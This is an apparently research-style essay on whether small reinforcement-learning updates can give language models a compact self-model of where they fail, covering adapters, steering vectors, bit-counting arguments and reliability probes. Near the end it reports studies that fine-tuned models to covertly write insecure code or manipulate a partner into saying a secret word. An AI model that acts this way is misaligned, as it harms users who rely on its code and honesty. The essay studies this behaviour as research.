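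Smaller models needed larger updates. In the 3-billion-parameter version, updating 16 numbers gave only 29% of the gain from full training, and updating 252 gave 80%. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the number of parameters needed to get within 5% of the best performance fell as the model grew. Morris and colleagues suggest that small updates may be enough because the model already has the knowledge it needs and only its style has to change, for example toward longer answers. A larger model presumably starts with more of that knowledge.

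Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same score, and with fewer than five numbers Llama hardly improved at all. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Thinking Machines ran their main reinforcement learning experiments on Llama because Qwen's developers report pretraining it on data that improves its maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added. If a model has already practiced such problems, 208 bits may be enough to bring back a habit but not to create one. This matters less for the argument here, since a self-model could also build on something the pretrained model already has.

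### One word can account for much of the gain

A *steering vector* is another kind of small update, and it makes it easier to see what changed. It is a list of numbers added to the model's internal state at a given layer, the same for every token and every prompt. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one such vector per layer with pass-or-fail rewards and froze everything else. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant training about 131,000 numbers, far more than in TinyLoRA but under 5% of the number in a rank-1 LoRA.

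Training steering vectors on GSM8K raised the instruction-tuned Llama model's score on that benchmark from 66% to 87%, the same gain as full training. The base version, which has had no training to follow instructions, rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% for full training. When trained and tested on MATH, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B model did better with steering vectors (51%) than with full training (44%), while the Llama base model did worse (22% against 27%). The rewards required a correct answer inside a specific box command. The base model's starting score of 1% on GSM8K probably reflects a failure to use the box as much as a failure at maths, and learning to use the box takes very little information.

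Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, then trained vectors at one layer at a time to see what each did. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made answers more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the start of each answer without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Llama had a similar but weaker preference for "Step".

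The last-layer vector has 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes only about 17 bits, so most of the benefit of this update needed a tiny fraction of its stored size. This supports the view that a few bits can have a large effect on a capable model.

It also shows why a small update is not evidence of a self-model. The word "To" improves the answers, though it contains no information about where the model tends to fail. The 13 numbers in TinyLoRA might do something similar, such as making answers longer. None of these experiments tested whether the trained model's decisions depended on its own weaknesses.

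Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, compared with 74% for Llama. An update that helps another model almost as much as the one it was trained in probably contains little that is specific to the original model, although closely related models may share weaknesses. Other transfers failed, including one in which vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse.

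A constant vector cannot hold a list of the tasks a model is bad at, but it could still affect tasks differently, because later layers combine it with the model's existing state. If that state contains a signal of low reliability, adding the vector might be enough to make the model act on the signal. Later sections cover whether such a signal exists and how small updates affect checking.

### Storing a change and finding it

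A change that fits into a few bits may still be hard to learn with a few trained numbers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared the two directly. Their aim was to guarantee how well a trained model does on new prompts from the same source. The guarantee subtracts a penalty from the measured accuracy, which is roughly

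√(C ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the update and m is the number of training prompts. The fewer bits the update takes, the less it can have memorized.

They used TinyLoRA with 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. After training, they rounded each number to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits per number, so the whole update is about 9,250 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes, before further compression. With the 456,285 maths prompts in the experiment, the penalty is about 8 percentage points. For a million-bit update, it would be 87 points, which would make the guarantee useless.

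The guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's by 9% to 51% across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. This is evidence that small updates can work outside maths, a question Morris and colleagues had left open.

However, this small adapter learned from rewards only indirectly. Zhu and colleagues first used rewards to train a much larger LoRA. They then had the model with the small adapter write its own answers, and trained the adapter to bring the probabilities for each token closer to those of the model with the larger LoRA. When they trained the small adapter on rewards alone, its reward on maths was about 10% lower after the same number of steps, and the guarantees were 15% lower on average.

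Matching another model at every token made better use of the same adapter than training on one reward per rollout, even though it provides far more information. If the information in the training signal alone determined how large an adapter has to be, matching at every token should have needed a larger one. How easily training can find good parameter values seems to matter as well as how much the adapter can store.

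Other results also suggest that an adapter's performance depends on more than its size. Thinking Machines compared two adapters of about 250 million parameters and found that the one in the attention layers did clearly worse in supervised training than the one in the layers that process each token separately. Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers did better than 16-bit ones, even after accounting for the extra storage. They also found that keeping more than two directions of each weight matrix reduced performance, and they suspect that the extra freedom made the few trained numbers harder to optimize. The 208 bits are therefore an upper limit on what one successful adapter held, and they don't imply that rewards can find every useful change of that size.

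### Outputs the model rarely produces

Because a group of rollouts that all fail contributes nothing, rewards can only reinforce what the model already produces.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how many more rewards a model needs as success becomes rarer. Their proofs cover a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the starting model produces that response with probability α, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to 1/α once α is small, so reducing α from one in ten to one in a thousand means that learning takes about a hundred times as many rewards.

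A model that can only guess needs an impossible number of attempts to get a long response right. With ten options for each of 20 tokens, a random guess is right once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a grader checks the response after every token, the model can get one token right at a time, so the number of guesses grows in proportion to the length of the response. The 20-token example then needs on the order of 200 guesses.

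This limit is probably milder for self-knowledge than for difficult proofs. A model is far more likely to write a short phrase such as "let me check" by chance than a long correct proof. But the phrase still has to appear often enough for rewards to show whether it helps. If the model writes it in one rollout out of a thousand, a run of 320,000 rollouts will contain about 320 examples. If the model writes it in one rollout out of a million, there is a 73% chance that the run contains none.

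Examples of the phrase also have to appear alongside rollouts without it, since only differences between outputs to the same prompt affect the update. If one rollout in a thousand contains a check, about 97% of the groups of 32 contain none. Only about 315 of the 10,000 problems would then provide evidence on whether checking raises the reward, and that evidence would be split among the kinds of task if the model had to learn to check on some and not on others.

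## How many bits a useful self-model needs

An update of a few hundred bits can improve a capable model's maths. Whether an update that small could also hold a useful self-model depends on how much information about itself the model needs. A full account of where a language model makes mistakes would be enormous, but most of it would never change a decision, so the third step of the argument should count only the bits that improve what the model does.

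### Counting bits by their value

Suppose a model can decide, for each question, whether to check its answer. Its *return* is the reward minus the cost of any check. With perfect self-knowledge, it would know which of its answers were wrong and check only those, and its average return would be V\*. If it never checks, its average return is V₀. The need for self-knowledge at a share s is then the fewest bits about itself that secure that share of the difference:

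B(s) = min I(M; G) such that V(G) ≥ V₀ + s(V\* − V₀)

M stands for the facts about the model's reliability and G for the settings of its gate. Their mutual information, I(M; G), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the gate's settings would be the same whatever the facts were, they contain no information about the model.

This way of counting follows a line of research on learning agents. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the engineer of a communication channel, who wants as many bits per second as possible, with a learner, for whom bits are only a means to reward. The paper repeats Howard's example that news of losing all your money on the stock market carries the same amount of information as news of having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally probable.

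They suggest that an agent should pursue a *learning target*, a limited body of information that meets two conditions. It should take few bits to learn, and an agent that knows only the target should lose little reward. Their main theorem bounds the total reward an agent loses while learning:

lost reward ≤ √(bits in the target × total price of information) + reward lost by knowing only the target

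The information ratio at each step is the square of the reward given up, divided by the bits gained. A coarser target reduces the reward given up and increases the bits gained. The theorem assumes that the agent never becomes less certain about its target. Policy-gradient training does not guarantee this, because one update can undo another. The bound is therefore a better guide to what is worth learning than to how fast a language model would learn it.

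*Rate-distortion theory* quantifies the trade-off between bits and error by giving the fewest bits that keep the average error within a chosen limit. Shannon developed it for lossy compression, where a smaller image file gives a blurrier picture. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) applies it to decisions, measuring error as the reward lost by not taking the best action (the paper's own algorithm uses the square of this loss). The rate-distortion function R(D) is then the minimum number of bits an agent must learn about its environment to keep its average loss at or below D.

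This function never rises as the tolerated loss grows, so a nearly optimal action never takes more bits to learn than the optimal one. It is also convex, so the first bits reduce the loss most and each further bit helps less. In simulations with up to 250 options of unknown value, Arumugam and Van Roy's agent often settled on a good option sooner than a standard method found the best one. With some settings, it also found the best option sooner than the standard method did.

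In both papers, the environment is whatever the agent is uncertain about. Lu and colleagues' first example is a set of coins with unknown biases. A model's pass rates on different kinds of task are much like those biases, except that the source of the uncertainty is the model itself.

### A gate with one threshold

The simplest gate compares a probability with a threshold. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify an input. In the version given by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining, where c is less than one half. The system should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less. If the penalty for declining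 is 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same rule for a language model. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

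so it should answer when p is above τ. They add that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows p.

The rule for checking has the same form. Suppose a check repairs a share r of errors, never spoils a right answer, and costs k. It then adds r(1 − p) to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile when

r(1 − p) > k, or p < 1 − k/r

If a check repairs 80% of errors and costs 0.10, the threshold is a pass rate of 0.875.

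A gate like this depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that if a classifier's penalty for declining is 0.2 and the probability is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They use this to train classifiers that decline well without estimating probabilities. A self-model can likewise replace a pass rate with one yes-or-no setting per kind of task.

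If a model stores only which side of the threshold its pass rate falls on, the old settings may be wrong once checks take more or less effort, whereas a stored pass rate would still give the right decision. Errors in the estimates are another problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for different classes do better. A language model could have a similar problem if it overestimated its reliability in law and underestimated it in algebra. One threshold would then work badly for both, and a separate setting for each could correct for the difference.

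### An illustration with 32 kinds of task

The numbers in this example are invented. A model faces 32 kinds of task equally often. Its pass rate is 0.95 on half of them (the strong kinds) and 0.50 on the other half (the weak kinds). As above, a check repairs 80% of errors, spoils no right answers and carries a penalty of 0.10.

On a weak kind, checking raises the pass rate from 0.50 to 0.90, which gives a return of 0.80 after the 0.10 deduction for checking. On a strong kind, it raises the pass rate only from 0.95 to 0.99, so the same deduction lowers the return to 0.89, below the 0.95 the model would get without checking. The model should therefore check only the weak kinds.

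| Policy | Strong kinds | Weak kinds | Mean return | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0% |
| Always check | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.845 | 62% |
| Check only the weak kinds | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 78% |
| Check exactly the wrong answers | 0.985 | 0.85 | 0.9175 | 100% |

A single global habit achieves 62% of the possible gain. Choosing between "always" and "never" takes at most one bit, and the right choice may be obvious without any information about this particular model. Using one bit for each of the 32 kinds achieves 78%. The remaining 22% requires knowing which individual answers are wrong.

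The 78% figure overstates the self-model's contribution, since most of it comes from checking. With the 32 bits, the mean return is 0.03 higher than that of a model that already checks everything, which is still a substantial share (41%) of the remaining possible gain.

The 32 bits are also slightly more than necessary. If the number of weak kinds is known to be 16, there are about 601 million possible sets of weak kinds, and identifying one takes 29.2 bits. Far fewer bits are enough if a slightly lower return is acceptable. A model that checks everything except eight of the strong kinds has a mean return of 0.860, halfway between always checking and checking only the weak kinds. Any eight of the 16 strong kinds will do, and about one in every 817 possible sets of eight contains only strong kinds, so specifying such a set takes roughly log2 817, or 9.7 bits. The first half of the improvement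 therefore takes about 10 bits and the second half about 19, as the convexity of the rate-distortion function would suggest.

### The cost of knowing single questions

A self-model needs many more bits to describe individual answers. *Metacognitive Information Theory* proposes measuring a confidence signal by how many bits it removes from the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. In the example, 72.5% of unchecked answers are right, which leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty per question. Knowing the kind of task reduces this by 0.21 bits, to 0.64.

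By this measure, knowing the kind of task provides only a quarter of the information in perfect self-knowledge, but a gate that uses it achieves more than three quarters of the gain. The same 32 settings work for any number of questions. The remaining 0.64 bits must be found again for each question, or about 640 bits for a thousand questions. The model can't store these bits in advance, so it would have to compute them from the question and its own working.

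Real models may be unable to get all of those bits. If a model has to decide before answering, part of its uncertainty is about which answer it will sample. Even after answering, it may be unable to distinguish a confident mistake from a correct answer. Perfect self-knowledge therefore gives an upper limit. A realistic limit would be lower, so the 78% would be a larger share of what the model could achieve.

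### When the check costs more or less

The value of the 32 settings depends heavily on the cost of a check. With the other numbers unchanged, the mean returns are:

| Cost of a check | Never | Always | Weak kinds only | Exactly the wrong answers | Benefit of a setting per kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.725 | 0.925 | 0.915 | 0.9395 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.9175 | 0.03 |
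| 0.22 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.815 | 0.8845 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.645 | 0.775 | 0.8625 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.725 | 0.545 | 0.725 | 0.835 | 0 |

The last column compares the best setting for each kind with the better of always checking and never checking. Below a cost of 0.04, a check is worthwhile even on the strong kinds, so the model should check everything. Above 0.40, a check isn't worthwhile even on the weak kinds. Knowing which kinds are weak helps only between these limits, and it helps most at 0.22, where always checking and never checking do equally well.

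The settings also stop helping if the kinds have pass rates that are too similar. If the pass rate were 0.725 on every kind, never checking and always checking would each give the same return as in the example, but knowing the kind would add nothing. A useful coarse self-model therefore requires kinds whose pass rates fall on different sides of the threshold, and a reward that penalizes unnecessary checks. Many training runs have no such penalty, because they score only the final answer.

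### How many rollouts the settings take

Suppose a learner doesn't know which kinds are weak. For each kind, it tries n rollouts with a check and n without, and keeps the option with the higher average return. By chance, it will sometimes keep the wrong one. If it treats the averages as normally distributed, the number of rollouts per option that limits this to a 5% chance is

n = 1.645² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

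Here Δ is the true difference in return between the two options, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of their rewards. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate q, the variance is q(1 − q). Each check subtracts the same amount from the reward, so this deduction affects Δ but not the variances.

- *Weak kind:* the pass rates are 0.50 and 0.90, so the variances are 0.25 and 0.09. The difference in return is 0.30. This gives n = 2.706 × 0.34 / 0.09, or about 10.
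- *Strong kind:* the pass rates are 0.95 and 0.99, so the variances are 0.0475 and 0.0099. The difference is 0.06. This gives n = 2.706 × 0.0574 / 0.0036, or about 43.

With two options for each kind and 16 kinds of each type, the total is 16 × 2 × (10 + 43), or about 1,700 rollouts. The normal approximation is rough for such small samples, but exact binomial calculations give similar chances of error, about 6% for a weak kind and just under 5% for a strong one.

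On average, between one and two of the 32 settings will be wrong, which lowers the expected return from 0.875 to about 0.866. Reducing the chance of error to 1% takes about twice as many rollouts. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) shows that the number of trials needed to find the best option grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error. Each further tenfold reduction in δ therefore adds about the same number of trials.

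The 1,700 rewards have a total entropy of about 490 bits. A setting that is right 95% of the time holds 0.71 bits of information about its kind, so all 32 settings together hold about 23 bits. The gate therefore ends up with roughly one in twenty of the bits the grader supplies, and the rest mostly reflect chance. Even at this rate, learning the settings would take only about half a percent of the 320,000 rollouts in the Thinking Machines run on MATH.

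### Why real training may need more

The calculation is for a learner that runs a separate experiment for each kind and keeps a tally. Policy-gradient training keeps no tally, and it has a *credit assignment* problem because it applies the same advantage to everything in a rollout. If rollouts with a check also tend to be longer or more careful, the update reinforces all these features together, and separating them takes more data.

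The calculation also assumes equal numbers of rollouts for both options, but the split is much less even if the model rarely checks. By the same formula, the total rises from 1,700 to about 2,400 if one rollout in ten contains a check, and to about 17,000 if one in a hundred does. The formula is only a rough guide in the latter case, because each kind has so few checks.

As the model improves, a weak kind may also approach the threshold of 0.875, where the two options earn nearly the same reward. At a pass rate of 0.85, checking adds only 0.02 to the return, and the formula requires about 1,060 rollouts per option. That one kind would need more rollouts than all 32 kinds in the original example combined. But a wrong setting there lowers the return by only 0.02 per question, so the settings that are hardest to learn are also the least valuable.

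Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to answer trivia questions or decline, using 12,096 responses per run, about seven times the estimate above. They tested three changes: comparing more answers at a time, training on each question with several error penalties, and making the reward follow the penalty stated in the prompt. None produced a consistent gain. The results show that several thousand rollouts can be too few to detect an improvement in a gate, even when the reward explicitly penalizes wrong answers. They don't show that training taught the model nothing about its reliability, because each comparison was between two trained versions of the model.

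### Why it may need fewer

The example treats the 32 kinds as unrelated, so the model learns nothing about trigonometry from a result in geometry. In practice, weaknesses probably cluster. If all 16 weak kinds shared a feature that the model could recognize, such as requiring long chains of arithmetic, the model would need only two settings, one for tasks with the feature and one for tasks without. Learning them would take about 107 rollouts by the same formula.

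Lu and colleagues discuss a mathematical version of this case, in which the expected reward of an option depends linearly on d features. An agent can then keep its average loss per step to ε or less with a target of at most d log2(1 + 1/ε) bits, however many options there are. With three features and a tolerated loss of 0.1, this is about 10 bits. For a given tolerated loss, the bound depends on how many features it takes to predict the model's failures, not on the number of kinds.

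The shared rule can also be wrong for some kinds of question. If one of the long-arithmetic kinds is easy for the model, the rule will make it check there unnecessarily and lose 0.06 per question. A hard kind without long arithmetic is a bigger problem, because the model won't check it and will lose 0.30 per question. A few extra bits for such exceptions may help more than all the bits used to refine the general rule.

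The count falls in a similar way when the same kinds of task are difficult for many models. Suppose that results from other models predict the right setting for 28 of the 32 kinds. Given that there are four exceptions, identifying them takes about 15 bits, the only bits specific to this model. If two of the four are unexpected weaknesses and two are unexpected strengths, correcting them adds about 0.02 to the mean return, and five sixths of that comes from the weaknesses. A gate based only on results from other models would therefore do nearly as well in this case.

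### What the count takes for granted

These figures are all for a model that can already recognize the 32 kinds. They include only the bits needed to set a gate in that model, which is like recording the positions of 32 labelled switches without describing the labels or the wiring.

The 32 bits would be useless to the model if it couldn't tell the kinds of question apart. It could memorize the kind of each training question, but at five bits per question (log2 32), 10,000 questions would take 50,000 bits, and the list would not cover any new question. Learning a general rule for sorting questions would be better, but pass-or-fail rewards teach one poorly because they don't identify a question's kind. The model would have to discover the groups and their pass rates at the same time.

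The model must also be able to check its answers usefully. As with TinyLoRA's 208-bit update, a few bits are enough only because pretraining has already supplied the rest of the information. A self-model can therefore be small only if the model already represents kinds of task, and perhaps its own uncertainty, before reinforcement learning begins.

### Why a finite system can still know its limits roughly

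A footnote in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), a study of models trained to predict their own accuracy, suggests that self-knowledge should be impossibly large. If a system has n bits of capacity and m of them hold its knowledge, a complete description of the limits of that knowledge has to fit into the remaining n − m bits. But those bits are also part of what the system knows, so the description must cover them too, and n − m bits would have to describe all n. Yax and colleagues compare this to a map of the world that must also contain a complete drawing of itself.

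They present the argument informally and say only that it is unclear whether a finite system can fully represent the limits of its knowledge. To prove this impossible, they would also have to assume that a description can't be much shorter than what it describes, which isn't true in general. Regular patterns compress well, and programmers have written short programs that print their own complete text. The argument is more convincing for a language model whose errors follow no simple pattern, because there is then no short way to list them all.

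A coarse description avoids the problem because it leaves almost everything out. Each of the 32 settings records only whether the model fails often enough at one kind of task for a check to be worth running. The settings don't list the model's knowledge or describe themselves. If the model also needed to track which settings were uncertain, one more bit per kind of task would bring the total to 64. Another layer, recording how reliable those bits were, would add 32 more. The model can stop adding layers when the next one wouldn't improve its decisions, which in this example is probably after the first layer.

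## What the model already holds before reinforcement learning

The 32 settings in the last section's example helped only because the model could already recognize the kinds of task and check an answer. Earlier training may also supply two things that would leave little for rewards to add: an internal signal that is low when the model's answer is likely to be wrong, and a stock of descriptions of how AI systems and people behave, one of which might fit the model.

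### Reading a signal along one direction

As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the model's *activation* at that token. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers fit the weights to predict something, without changing the model.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest kinds. They give the model a question and record the activation h at its last token, before the model has written anything. Then they let the model answer and grade the result. With μ₊ as the average activation before right answers and μ₋ as the average before wrong ones, the probe's direction and score are

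w = μ₊ − μ₋

s = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the activation lies on the side of the right answers. Researchers usually measure such a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random question the model gets right scores higher than a random question it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Connecting such a signal to a decision takes few bits because the model scores each possible next token in much the same way, as a weighted sum of its final activation. Let u be the weights for a token that begins a check. If an adapter adds g(t − s)u to that activation, it raises the token's score by g(t − s)‖u‖² (ignoring the rescaling the model applies here). Checking becomes more likely when s is below the threshold t and less likely when s is above it. If the model already has both directions, the connection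 needs only the two numbers g and t, or 32 bits at 16 bits each. The behavior may be as accessible as the signal, since Sinii and colleagues cite research that found a single direction for backtracking too.

Training must still find the two directions, and the estimate of 32 bits leaves that out.

### Signals of knowing and not knowing

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters could predict their own success. In one method, the model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was true. In another, they trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

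After training on trivia, P(IK) helped separate the arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on these tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint, although the training questions had included neither.

Kadavath and colleagues noticed that such a predictor might learn only how hard a question is in general, so they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, and generalized slightly better when trained on its own results than on the other's. The small differences suggest that much of what P(IK) learned was how hard questions are for both models. Because this method trains the predictor, it doesn't show how much of the signal was there before training.

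Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal, present before chat training, that separates entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't (*Do I Know This Entity?*). They asked the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Across all four types of entity, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one unknown-entity feature was active on both "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men", an invented film.

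The same features affected the chat version's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature's direction from its weights greatly reduced how often it declined. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model decline a question about a famous player, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

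The features meet the definition of a self-model because they track what the model can recall, and altering them changes a decision. The base model already had these features and later training linked them to declining, which also fits the argument. But Gemma's developers used examples to teach the model to decline, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards could make the same link. An invented player is also unknown to every model, so the features might track how famous a name is, which would be a difficulty that models share. To test this, researchers could use entities that one model can recall facts about and a similar model can't.

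The chat model made little use of the signal when asked about it directly. It leaned toward yes when asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, even an unknown one, and strengthening the features changed its answers only slightly.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish right from wrong answers when the model doesn't decline to answer. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. This feature was also active in ordinary text, for example on a sentence about a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model may therefore be reusing a general concept of missing information to represent gaps in its own knowledge.

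### How far the signals transfer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same model's results, but its only input was a separate system's numerical summary of the question's text. The table shows the AUROC of both methods for two of the models.

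| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama 3.1 8B: text only | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Birth years | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

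Outside trivia, the probe did better than the text-only classifier on everything except GSM8K, where the probe was close to guessing. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the model's reliability beyond the topic of the question.

The model doesn't seem to have one reliability signal for everything. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted separate probes on the narrower sets of questions, most of the resulting directions were nearly at right angles to each other. A gate that covered several subjects might therefore need a separate connection for each subject, with its own gain and threshold.

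Finding a direction took little data, however. The trivia probe worked well with only 160 graded answers, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from nearly 49,000. The 160 grades contained at most 160 bits. Reinforcement learning with 32 rollouts per problem would produce 160 rewards in five problems. The researchers used another 10,000 questions to choose the layer, but choosing one of 20 layers takes less than 5 bits. The direction consists of thousands of numbers, but apart from the bits in the grades and the layer choice, all the information in it came from activations that the model already produced.

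The probe's formula finds the direction from 160 grades, so finding it takes little information about the model's successes. Policy-gradient training would probably need many more rewards, because it doesn't sort activations directly by whether the answer was right, as the formula does.

At least some models hold a signal for maths, even though a probe fitted on trivia doesn't find it on GSM8K. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on maths problems and tested them on held-out ones. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC across three maths benchmarks, including GSM8K, was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the question.

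Lugoloobi and colleagues also separated what people find hard from what the model finds hard. They used about 4,000 problems from a school maths contest, with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes ranked the problems by human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the model's own success rate, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.64. Still, for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, a probe fitted on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did. The activations therefore contain information beyond human difficulty, though it could be about what language models in general find hard.

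The signal was weaker when the model reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible, non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present but harder to read. The result may also depend more on what happens during the reasoning, which a probe can't read in advance. A gate applied before the model starts to reason may therefore have less information to use in the models that reason longest.

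A developer can already use such a signal outside the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that used probe scores to choose which of several models received each problem. On MATH, it matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on contest problems that were harder for humans, even among problems it solved reliably.

### What a successful probe leaves open

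A probe might calculate the answer itself instead of finding a signal that the model already has. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examines this possibility for sums. Its probes recovered the first digit of the correct answer even when the model wrote a wrong one. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have been accurate as soon as the two numbers were available. They were accurate only in the deeper layers, which suggests that the model had done some of the calculation, but the paper does not conclude that the model had a clean representation of the right answer.

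A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model nine sentences and added a large vector to its activations on one of them. They then asked the model to identify that sentence. Early in pretraining, a probe identified it 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%, so the gain came almost entirely from the model's use of the information.

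The same kind of probe reached 37.2% on a network with random weights, well above the 11.3% it got with shuffled labels. Even an untrained network carries traces of a disturbance forward, so a probe can read a signal that the model didn't learn. An added vector is also different from a natural difference in reliability. Unlike most of the probe results, Ferrando and colleagues' result comes from altering the signal, which changed the model's decisions.

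### Choosing a description instead of building one

Pretraining text describes many people and AI systems, including cautious investors, careless programmers and assistants that double-check their work. To predict such text, a model has to represent what these characters tend to do. Training could then give the model a self-description by making it behave like a character it already represents.

If N descriptions are equally likely beforehand, choosing one takes log2 N bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 descriptions and 20 bits for a million. Otherwise, a more likely description takes fewer bits than a less likely one.

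These bits are useful only if one of the descriptions fits. The 32 yes-or-no settings in the last section allow more than four billion combinations, and 1,000 ready-made profiles cover almost none of them. If the profiles were unrelated to the model's actual weaknesses, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that using any of them would earn more reward than checking everything. For selection to work, something must make the profiles resemble the model. Descriptions of typical AI weaknesses might resemble it, but that would again reflect shared difficulty. Text written before this model existed is unlikely to describe a weakness that is unusual to it.

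Experiments on *behavioral self-awareness* come closest to testing the idea. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow a pattern without ever describing it to them, then asked the models about themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these settings:

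- The model always chooses the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one.
- It writes code with security flaws.
- It steers a conversation so that the other person says a secret word.

After training, questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" tested whether the model's self-description matched its training. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer was enough. With this adapter, 100% of answers about risk and 85% about code matched the trained behavior, compared with 100% and 82% for a much larger adapter. In the secret-word game, the small adapter did somewhat worse than the large one (66% against 72% for one word, 56% against 68% for the other). A single trained steering vector did as well as the small adapter or slightly better.

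In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used such an adapter to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices. They then compared what the adapter added to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay almost entirely along one line, so the adapter was acting much like a constant steering vector. The tokens most favored by the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

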